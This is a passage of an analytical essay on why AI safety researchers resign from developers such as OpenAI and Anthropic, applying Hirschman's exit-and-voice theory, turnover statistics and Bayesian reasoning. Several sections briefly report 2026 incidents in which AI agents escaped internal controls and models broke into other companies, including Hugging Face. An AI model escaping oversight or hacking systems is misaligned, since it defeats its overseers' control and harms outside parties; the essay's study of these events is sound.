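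Chance may also have helped Coxon's posts spread. Lichtenberg described what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can begin for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true claim or a false one. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes, paddo noted. This shows that he planned the announcement, as most people with a message would, but it does not explain 169 million views.

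Coxon's resignation differed from the earlier ones in all these respects, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The number of views also tells us little about whether he was right, because the evidence for his claims doesn't depend on how many people saw them.

### What followed and what the resignation caused

When Coxon resigned, public concern about AI was already rising, partly because of a series of security incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents began escaping controls inside OpenAI in May, that some of them hacked other companies in July, including the AI model host Hugging Face, and that OpenAI began to disclose this only at the end of that month. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign to stop the development of superintelligence, and accounts differ on some of the dates, but news reports also place the incidents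 before the resignation. Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models about a week apart, and that both companies paused some evaluations.

The July letter, whose signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also came before Coxon's resignation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

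Politicians reacted quickly to Coxon. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg thought no earlier warning from inside the industry had produced such an immediate response from both American parties. But the week before, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

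The Trump administration's position hardly changed. Days before the resignation, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). On the day of the resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America could not pause because China would not. Three weeks later, Trump met technology executives and again said the country must not lose its lead, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). In November he said he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details. There is no sign that either leader was responding to Coxon.

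At Anthropic, the change was larger but its cause is unclear. On September 12, Amodei said that using an extra year or two to advance alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). On November 30, in a second essay on pacing, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay weakens paddo's September claim that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "changed nothing", but six weeks at one company falls far short of a ban on improving capabilities.

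| What happened after September 8 | What had happened before | Did the resignation cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton described their fears publicly | Employees of several companies had signed the July letter | Largely, since they were responding to Coxon |
| Cruz and British politicians called the danger urgent | The summer's incidents had alarmed many people | Probably the timing, perhaps not the concern |
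| Sanders and Casar continued work on their bill | They had announced it the week before | No, though it may have won the bill more attention |
| Amodei called for a slower pace | He had signed the July letter and often warned of the risks | Possibly some of the timing and emphasis |
| Anthropic delayed its next model | The incidents had already led it to pause some evaluations | Unknown |
| The Trump administration stressed competition with China | It had taken the same position before | No visible effect |

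A better test would compare what happened with what would have happened if Coxon had left quietly. Internal messages could come close to providing that comparison, for example if they showed that Anthropic's leaders began planning the delay before September 8 or that they discussed the resignation when they decided to delay. Without such records, the summer's security incidents are at least as good an explanation, because they gave both companies a practical reason to slow down.

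Coxon's warning may also have had effects he did not want. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The criticism is reasonable, since Coxon appealed directly only to other researchers. Marcus went further, arguing that a decade of talk about extinction has made the frontier developers richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money whenever somebody says AI could kill everyone. His argument has the same weakness as the claim that Coxon changed Anthropic's plans. Investment and warnings have grown together, but so have the systems' abilities and the companies' revenue, and investors would probably have responded to those anyway.

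Although they disagree about extinction, Marcus also wants governments to restrain the companies. He told Fox Business in October that AI would cost human lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were inadequate (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

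## What departures do to the company left behind and to its rivals

A researcher who resigns in protest may reach a larger audience, but the company loses someone who might have objected to its next mistake. Hirschman's theory began with a similar loss, when he tried in the 1960s to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the businesses with the most cargo to ship switched to trucks, and they were also the customers who would have complained loudest. The government owned and subsidized the railways, so managers did not much mind losing the revenue. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents most likely to complain are also the first to leave.

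### When the best critics leave first

Competition has this effect only under certain conditions. First, the people who care most about quality must have somewhere better to go. Hirschman pointed out that a price rise first drives away the customers who value a product least, while a fall in quality can first drive away those who value it most, if a better, more expensive brand exists. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, those customers will be the last to leave.

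The same is true of employees. In an invented example, a company's pay is worth 100 points to its researchers, and its safety practices rate 8 out of 10. Each step in that rating adds 10 points for a researcher who worries about safety and 2 for a colleague who worries less. Both prefer the company to either of the rivals in the table. Then the company's safety rating falls to 6.

| Rival | Worried researcher | Less worried colleague | Who leaves |
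|---|---|---|---|
| Pay worth 90, safety rating 8 | 160 for staying, 170 for moving | 112 for staying, 106 for moving | The worried researcher |
| Pay worth 105, safety rating 4 | 160 for staying, 145 for moving | 112 for staying, 113 for moving | The colleague |

A company loses its critics to rivals that are more careful and its other employees to rivals that only pay better. Anthropic has been a more careful alternative for OpenAI's safety researchers since 2021.

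Second, managers must be able to bear the loss, as the subsidized railways could. OpenAI evidently can. Its annualized revenue reached about $40 billion in August 2026, up more than 66 percent since the end of 2025, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Hirschman suspected that some lazy organizations even welcome a little competition because it draws away their most troublesome customers.

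### OpenAI's long-term safety staff

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2024, he said that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of future, very powerful AI (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

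Kokotajlo's estimate is plausible, although he had left that April and so was counting partly from outside. OpenAI, replying to Goldman, praised its own safety record but gave no number. Goldman named ten people who had gone, including Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo, William Saunders and the two researchers OpenAI dismissed in April makes 14, though Kokotajlo may have counted different people. The loss was also fast by OpenAI's standards. The group lost nearly half its members within months, whereas the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about a third of the company's employees left within two years of joining.

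Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, later said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His count included the people who build guardrails, run evaluations and write the rules for how models should behave. He also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of the teams OpenAI dissolved. Kokotajlo's number covered only work on future systems, so the two are consistent.

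Hirschman's argument depends less on the number of staff than on who is willing to object. A company could replace 14 critics with 50 capable engineers and still hear fewer objections. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company is "shaped by what the majority thinks", and that the incentives there favor the conclusion that the company should win the race.

The loss of one person can matter a great deal, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with a model of how crowds form. Suppose ten members of a team privately oppose a launch. One would object alone, another if one colleague already had, a third if two had, and so on, so all ten end up objecting. If the person who would object alone has resigned, none of the other nine objects, even though their opinions haven't changed. A resignation can also give colleagues the courage to speak, as Coxon's did, but only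 once, while the person who would have spoken first is missing from every later meeting.

### The end of three safety teams

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, days after its two leaders resigned. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research, and Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days later, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee and disclosed that it was training its next frontier model. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, becoming the third leader of the team's work to leave within three months.

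The Mission Alignment team was smaller and had a different job. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the transfers. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) noted that the company was spreading its safety and mission work across its research and product groups at the time. Achiam had left OpenAI by August. A seven-person team that promoted the mission probably had little power over launches, so its end is weaker evidence that OpenAI became less cautious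 than the end of Superalignment is.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the third team, Preparedness, at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In July the company had also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

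OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's removal as the team's head. But the Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and both sides agree that OpenAI had divided responsibility by subject, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

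The company described the reorganization as streamlining before its public offering. Greg Brockman said it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That could be an improvement. TNW noted that warnings can be filed with a central risk team and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers can influence a model during development. But a specialist inside a product group may have to oppose a manager who wants to launch, and no single team sees all the risks together. Whether this strengthens or weakens voice therefore depends on who can stop a launch, which OpenAI has not made clear.

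### Whether departures weakened caution

When a company loses its critics and becomes less careful, either change may have caused the other. In his essay for Lawfare, Salib favored the view that declining care led to the departures in 2024. Causation can also run both ways, since one lapse can drive out the people who would have prevented the next. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish these explanations.

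| Evidence | If departures weakened caution | If weaker caution caused departures |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of cuts to testing or safety research | The cuts come after the departures | The cuts come first |
| Critics who leave for unrelated reasons, such as illness | The company becomes less careful afterwards | Little changes |
| Comparison of teams inside one company | Teams that lost critics become less careful than similar teams | All teams become less careful together |
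| People who replace the critics | They object less often | They object as often and get the same refusals |

For Superalignment, the timing mostly supports Salib. OpenAI's leaders were refusing the team computing power well before Leike resigned, and he gave the low priority of safety as his reason (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). But most of Kahn's sources thought the refusals got worse once Sutskever stopped coming to work, six months before he formally resigned, which suggests that his absence did weaken the team. Sutskever's quarrel with Altman could have had the same effect even if he had kept coming to work.

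The events of 2026 are harder to fit to either explanation. In early August, days after the change to Preparedness, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This suggests that OpenAI had not lost its caution along with its safety leaders, but the Hugging Face attack had just caused widespread alarm and may have made the company more careful for a time despite the departures. OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether former Preparedness staff had pressed for it.

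OpenAI could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how long it tested each model, what share of its computing power went to safety research and how often safety staff asked for a delay. Without such figures, the evidence that people left in 2024 because OpenAI gave safety a low priority is stronger than the evidence that their departure made later models more dangerous.

### The founding of Anthropic

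Employees who think their company is careless can also leave together and start a competitor. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, who oversaw safety and policy there, left with several colleagues, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021. When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure, it said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

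Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had shared two beliefs while there. They thought AI models would keep improving with more computing power, and that the models needed "something in addition to just scaling", by which he meant alignment or safety. Daniela Amodei told a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022 that they had wanted to make a focused bet on research with a small group of people who agreed about AI safety.

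Dario Amodei gave a fuller explanation to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. He said the group had left OpenAI because of a disagreement over how to sell AI and make deals like the one with Microsoft, and denied that the group had left because of that deal or because its members opposed selling AI. He called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and said people with a different vision should leave with colleagues they trust and carry it out. If the new company does well, he said, others will copy it. He thought this would change a former employer's behavior more than arguing with a boss would.

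This argument against voice comes from someone who had far more influence at OpenAI than most dissenters do. It gives the failed-voice explanation some support, since Amodei evidently had argued with OpenAI's leaders and thought little of the results. But he thought founding a company would usually work better even where managers listen, and he was not claiming that OpenAI's leaders had listened less than most. He was also speaking four years later, as the head of a successful company with an interest in presenting its founding as good for everyone.

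### A better example or another competitor

Anthropic calls the hoped-for effect a "race to the top". Amodei's main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic invested in it early, when it had no commercial use, and other companies then expanded their own interpretability work, partly because none of them wanted to look less responsible.

Safety policies followed a similar pattern. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind a comparable document in May 2024. The order suggests imitation, but the British government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google might have written them anyway. Rivals can also influence each other to loosen their policies. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements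 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic retreated from its own commitments to pause.

Critics think Anthropic's founders mainly added a competitor to the race. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not want to speed up AI progress and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. But The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT within weeks. The launch set off much of the present race. If that account is right, Anthropic sped up its main rival before releasing a product, even though it had held Claude back.

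Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in estimated annualized revenue, with $47 billion against $40 billion, according to CTech. Its success puts pressure on OpenAI, but not necessarily to be safer. Customers who switch to Claude because it writes better code give OpenAI a reason to improve its coding products, but not to address the founders' objections, which most of those customers never shared. Amodei's plan would work best if buyers rewarded safety itself, or if regulators required all developers to follow the leading company's practices.

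Anthropic's defenders can reply that Google, Meta and Chinese companies would have raced without it, and that at least one leading developer should be worried about the danger. This argument is stronger now than in 2021, when far fewer companies were competing and one more made a bigger difference. On the available evidence, Anthropic has probably both improved its rivals' safety practices and made them hurry. The improvements look more fragile, since rewriting a policy is much easier for a company than withdrawing from a race.

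### Exchanging dissatisfied employees

Hirschman described a case in which competition produces a lot of exit but no improvement. Suppose every brand of a product has the same defect. Customers who discover it in one brand switch to another, discover it there too and move on again. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, so it can't tell from its sales that anything is wrong. The customers would do better to join forces and complain to a single producer.

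Some staff have moved between rival AI developers. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue his research on superalignment. Schulman followed in August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. About six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a new company led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Barret Zoph, a researcher who announced his departure from OpenAI on the same day as Murati, had returned by February 2026, according to Platformer. That month OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, a job he held for about five months.

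The exchange has been very unequal, however. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, so OpenAI should have noticed a loss that Hirschman's firms would not. But the figure covers engineers of all kinds, many of whom moved for money or more interesting work, and managers who see only the total could reasonably respond by raising pay. TNW noted that Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers in 2025, and nobody has suggested that they moved because Meta was more cautious. Schulman's statement would also have given OpenAI's leaders little reason to change how they treated alignment research.

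When worried researchers move mostly in one direction, they collect at one company. Their research continues, perhaps with better support, but the public may still be less safe, because a catastrophe at any developer could harm everyone. In an invented example, a company with 20 worried researchers has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With 10 the chance is 8 percent, and with 30 it is 3 percent, because each additional researcher catches fewer new problems than the last. If two companies have 20 each, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 7.8 percent. If ten researchers move from one to the other, it rises to about 10.8 percent. They could make up for this only if their work at the new company reduced the danger elsewhere, for example by producing methods that their old employer adopted.

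When Coxon left the industry altogether after trying two companies, no rival gained what Anthropic lost. The same is true of Joe Benton's move to METR. Such departures also show more clearly than a move to a rival that the person objects to something the companies have in common. But they remove a critic from the whole industry, and the company can replace that critic with someone less worried.

Hirschman advised customers who keep switching among equally faulty brands to press for a remedy together. The employees of several developers did something like this in their July 2026 letter, without anyone having to change jobs. They addressed the government partly because they had no single management to complain to.

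## How much departures reveal

Outsiders usually learn about a disagreement inside an AI developer when an employee resigns and talks about it. They rarely hear about an employee who objected and got what she wanted, one who gave up and stayed, or one who left without giving a reason. What public resignations show about a company depends on how many of these other employees there are.

In an invented example, 100 employees at each of two companies raise a serious safety objection in the same year.

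| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that managers act on | 70 | 10 |
| Objections that fail | 30 | 90 |
| Employees who leave after failing | 10 | 10 |
| Employees who leave and explain why in public | 5 | 5 |

Company B ignores nearly everyone, but its employees would lose valuable unvested shares by leaving, so most stay. Outsiders see five critics from each company and have no reason to think one listens better than the other.

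Even prominent people often leave quietly. The physicist Xi Yin reportedly joined OpenAI in late May 2026 and announced on November 3 that he was leaving early to explore new directions, according to 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026). The same article relayed a report that Ruochen Wang, who had led development of ChatGPT's voice product, had left OpenAI and returned to China. It mentions no objection by either to how OpenAI was run. They may have had none or kept it to themselves. Successful objections are even harder to find. Outsiders know about the researchers who say they changed OpenAI's politics only because those researchers talked to Curi.

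### Studies of other workplaces

Researchers who study ordinary workplaces can count everyone who quits, including people who leave quietly. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit*, followed 136 restaurants over two periods. They looked at whether managers were open to change, took part in decisions and had access to the organization's resources. More employee voice went with higher turnover in restaurants where managers scored low on these measures, and with lower turnover where they scored high.

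This is some of the best support for the failed-voice explanation, because it links speaking up to leaving where managers could not or would not respond. It also suggests that a sympathetic manager is not enough. An Anthropic manager who shares an employee's fears about the AI race but cannot stop it is much like a restaurant manager who agrees that the kitchen needs another cook but has no budget for one. However, the study compared whole restaurants, so it cannot show that the people who spoke up were the ones who left.

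People may also stop speaking up long before they go. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting before leaving*, studied 499 managers in the restaurant industry and found that those who intended to leave spoke up less. Emotional commitment to the company did not predict voice, which counts against Hirschman's claim that loyalty encourages it. If AI researchers behave similarly, one of them could lose faith in the leadership, fall silent and resign a year later. There would be no recent objection that managers had rejected, even though the researcher left because speaking up seemed hopeless. However, the study measured intentions to leave, and some of those managers may never have quit.

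Studies disagree about whether formal voice procedures are linked to lower turnover. *Voice More and Stay Longer* (Lam, Loi and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1986 study by Spencer that linked voice mechanisms to lower turnover among hospital nurses. *Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates* (Batt, Colvin and Keefe, 2002) used a 1998 survey of telecommunications workplaces. It found lower quit rates where a union represented the workers, even after controlling for pay, and where workers took part in problem-solving groups or self-directed teams. Nonunion dispute-resolution procedures made no apparent difference. The reporting channels at AI developers are more like those procedures than like a union, since the company writes the rules and runs the process.

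*Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention* (Delery, Gupta and colleagues, 2000), a study of American trucking firms, shows how easily the effect of good pay can be mistaken for the effect of listening to workers. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,072 firms and had enough data to analyze quit rates at 157. Firms where more drivers had access to a formal grievance procedure had lower quit rates, but they were also more likely to have a union and to give drivers more paid days off. The researchers therefore added possible causes to their statistical model one group at a time and measured how much additional variation in quit rates each group explained.

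| Added to the model | Additional variation explained |
|---|---|
| Size, age and type of firm | 24.0% |
| Share of drivers in a union | 4.2% |
| Pay, benefits and how often drivers got home | 16.2% |
| Grievance procedures, a say in decisions and seniority rules | 1.3%, not statistically significant |

Once the researchers had accounted for pay and benefits, voice added almost nothing to the explanation of resignations. This order favors pay, because any effect that pay and voice share is counted under whichever is entered first. The researchers also recorded whether a grievance procedure existed, not whether anyone used it. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from few resignations that an AI developer listens to its employees, since they may be staying for the pay.

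Unlike these surveys, experiments can show what happens when an employer starts listening. *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2022) reports a trial at a large Indian clothing manufacturer whose employees had just received a raise about a third as big as they expected. The company randomly chose 916 of 1,871 workers and invited them to answer a confidential survey about their jobs, supervisors and pay. Those workers were 20 percent less likely to quit over the following months, and the effect was strongest among the most disappointed. *Sotto Voce* (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, 2021) reports a second trial, which tested a phone-based tool for sending the employer anonymous messages. Workers with access to the tool had a quit rate 10 percent lower than the control group's, though only 5 percent of them used it.

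These trials are good evidence that a chance to speak can make people stay. They also make it harder to use resignations to measure whether voice works, because workers in the first trial got a chance to complain but no promise that anything would change. An AI developer might likewise reduce resignations by holding sincere discussions with its staff while still launching every model on the original schedule. The second trial also suggests that a reporting channel may reassure employees even if they rarely use it.

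It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI researchers. The garment workers earned roughly $100 a month, and 18 percent of them quit within five months. Workers in these industries mostly complain about their own pay and treatment, which an employer can improve, but a survey will do little to reassure a researcher who fears a catastrophe. The truck drivers may have more in common with AI researchers than they seem to. Delery and colleagues thought that drivers might identify more with their occupation than with their employer, and so care less about having a say in how the company is run. The same may be true of safety researchers who continue the same research at one company after another.

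The studies are most useful for showing what to ask about AI developers. The size of an effect in a restaurant or a clothing factory is a poor guide to its size at OpenAI, but it makes sense in all three to ask whether managers had the power to act and whether employees stayed because of their pay.

### Turnover at AI developers

Estimates of turnover at AI developers come mostly from firms that analyze public career profiles. SignalFire (2025) calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The last column below converts its figures into yearly losses, assuming people leave at a steady rate.

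| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta, all divisions | 64% | 20% |

These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company, so Meta serves here as a comparison with large technology firms in general. By that standard OpenAI's turnover was ordinary, even though most of the best-known public resignations happened there. Anthropic kept its staff better than any of the others but still had a public critic in Coxon. A company's turnover is therefore a poor guide to how many public critics it will have.

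The figures have several weaknesses. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and do not always update them. The estimates cover every kind of job and do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, which matters for Meta because it laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so each employee accounts for about one percentage point of its figure.

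More recent figures compare hiring with departures. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. SignalFire had calculated similar ratios for engineers in 2025, which OODA Loop reported as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Both firms rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third among these three, but Zeki's figure for Anthropic is about eight times SignalFire's.

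Such ratios depend on how fast a company is hiring as well as on how many people leave. If a company makes r hires for each departure and its staff grows by a share g in a year, departures that year equal g / (r − 1) of the staff it started with. Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic since 2022 and 97 percent at OpenAI. At those growth rates, Zeki's ratios put annual departures at about 7 percent of the starting staff at Anthropic and 21 percent at OpenAI, which is broadly consistent with the retention figures. SignalFire's ratios put them at about 90 and 82 percent, which is not believable. SignalFire probably measured a different group of employees or a period of slower growth.

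Most of DeepMind's departures do not look like protests. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the losses also coincided with stricter rules on publishing research. Complaints about those rules concern voice, as Miles Brundage's did at OpenAI.

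### Who left OpenAI after the staff letter

Employees of one company face roughly the same labor market, so comparing those who disagree with each other can help separate the effect of disagreement from that of ease of leaving. OpenAI's November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return allows a rough comparison because the list of signatures leaked several times as it grew. After Mira Murati and two other senior leaders announced in late September 2024 that they were leaving, a contributor to an online forum compared the leaked lists with 56 full-time employees who had left since the letter.

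| When the employee signed | Employees | Known departures | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 | 505 | at least 24 | 4.8% |
| Among the next 197 | 197 | at least 13 | 6.6% |
| Later or never | 68 | at least 19 | 27.9% |

People who signed late or never were almost six times as likely to leave within ten months as the first signers. Eleven of those 19 had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it.

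The tally is imprecise. The signature document reportedly crashed, so some people may have been listed long after they tried to sign. Others may have been away that weekend. A commenter doubted that two of the 19 were full-time employees, but without them the share would still be 25 percent. The count also includes dismissals, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's.

The compiler probably missed more departures among little-known employees than among well-known safety researchers, but that can't explain most of the gap. If the first 505 signers had left at the same rate as the last group, about 141 of them would have left, and the compiler would have missed 117 of those departures.

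Length of service may explain more of it. According to Pasricha, OpenAI's staff had grown from 375 in February 2023 to 770 by the time of the letter, so about half were new and had yet to earn most of their shares. If newcomers signed sooner than longer-serving employees, the early signers had a financial reason to stay that was unrelated to Altman. Superalignment researchers may also have had better job offers than many of their colleagues.

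Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that people who disagreed with the majority of the staff were more likely to leave. This is evidence against the simplest form of the labor-market explanation, in which people leave just because they can. It does not show that the 19 had raised objections or that managers had rejected them. Some may have decided that objecting was pointless after the staff forced out most of the directors.

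### What a resignation should change

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that voice works at a company and that it fails, meaning that managers routinely reject well-founded safety objections. Then an employee resigns publicly. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that voice fails:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a public resignation if voice fails ÷ chance of one if voice works)

Before a public resignation, an observer might give even odds that voice fails at a developer. If such a resignation is three times as likely where voice fails as where it works, the odds of failure rise to 3 to 1, or a 75 percent probability. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, they rise to 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent.

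The ratio may be close to 1 when employees lose little by leaving, because someone at a large company will probably resign publicly in any given year whether or not managers listen. The invented numbers below show what an outsider should conclude from a year with a public resignation and from a year without one.

| Cost of leaving and speaking | Chance of a public resignation if voice fails | Chance if voice works | Probability that voice fails, after a resignation | Probability that voice fails, after a year without one |
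|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6% | 2% | 75% | 49% |
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Low | 90% | 75% | 55% | 29% |

Silence is almost worthless as evidence when people face a heavy penalty for speaking out. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements penalized criticism, so the absence of public critics in that period should not have reassured anyone. If people can speak out with little penalty, an outsider learns more from a quiet year than from a resignation, because the quiet year is more surprising.

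Easy exit does not necessarily push the ratio toward 1. If people resigned publicly only after managers had rejected their objections, a strong labor market would make such resignations common only where voice fails. A resignation would then be better evidence of failed voice than it is in a weaker market. The argument therefore depends on how often people resign publicly for reasons that would have remained even if managers had listened. Steven Adler's and Jacob Coxon's objections to the AI race suggest that this happens fairly often.

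Several resignations are stronger evidence than one, but usually by less than their number suggests. If ten resignations were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise even odds to about 6 to 1. Resignations are rarely independent, though, because a single event, such as the breakup of a team, can prompt several people to leave, and one person's resignation can encourage another.

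What a person says on leaving can matter more than the number of people who leave. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, for example, was specific, and other insiders confirmed it. If an account like that is ten times as likely where voice fails as where it works, it raises even odds that voice failed to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. A statement that objects only to the AI race may be about equally likely in both cases, so it would barely change the odds. But Leike's account concerned one team in one period, so it is much better evidence about how OpenAI treated its Superalignment team in 2024 than about how it treats objections now.

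### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different patterns among people who resign publicly.

| Evidence | Failed-voice explanation | Labor-market explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier complaints | Most people objected inside first, and managers refused | Many never objected inside, or had some success |
| Destinations | Places without the problem they objected to | Wherever they can afford to go, including rivals with the same problem |
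| Timing | Soon after a refusal or a disputed decision | Soon after shares vest, a chance to sell them, a good offer or the end of a restrictive contract |
| Differences between companies | More public resignations where staff say that managers ignore them | More where leaving and speaking cost less, whatever staff say about managers |
| A collapse in demand for AI researchers | Dissenters still resign publicly after refusals | Public resignations fall sharply, though internal complaints continue |

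The record of earlier complaints slightly supports the labor-market explanation. Only three of the ten well-known people who clearly resigned said they had objected internally before leaving. But some of the others raised concerns as part of their jobs, and some may have stopped speaking up before they left, as the managers in Burris and colleagues' study did.

Where people go next reveals less about why they left than it seems to. Nolan reported that 60 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. One would expect this when rivals are bidding for staff. People also move in the opposite direction from what safety concerns would predict. Three important members of the Claude Code team left Anthropic within two weeks in the fall of 2026, and one of them, the product leader Cat Wu, joined OpenAI, according to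 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*. Public critics more often go to nonprofits or leave the industry, so most of them are probably not looking for higher pay. But many may have savings that let them afford such a move. A critic who left without savings or another offer would be better evidence against the labor-market explanation.

The timing of several resignations fits a grievance better than a financial motive. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the week it began testing advertisements, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. The timing shows that a decision or a fear prompted them to leave, but it does not show that they had tried to change anything first. Some former OpenAI employees began to speak after the company dropped its ban on criticism, which is evidence that what people stand to lose by speaking affects whether they do.

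There are too few well-known resignations to support much of a conclusion about differences between companies, even between OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for many of the same people in the same city. Nine of the ten came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, though OpenAI was only about two and a half times as large at the end of 2023, with 770 employees to Anthropic's 300. This could suggest a problem particular to OpenAI, but adding Coxon and Joe Benton makes the count nine to three, which is close to the difference in size.

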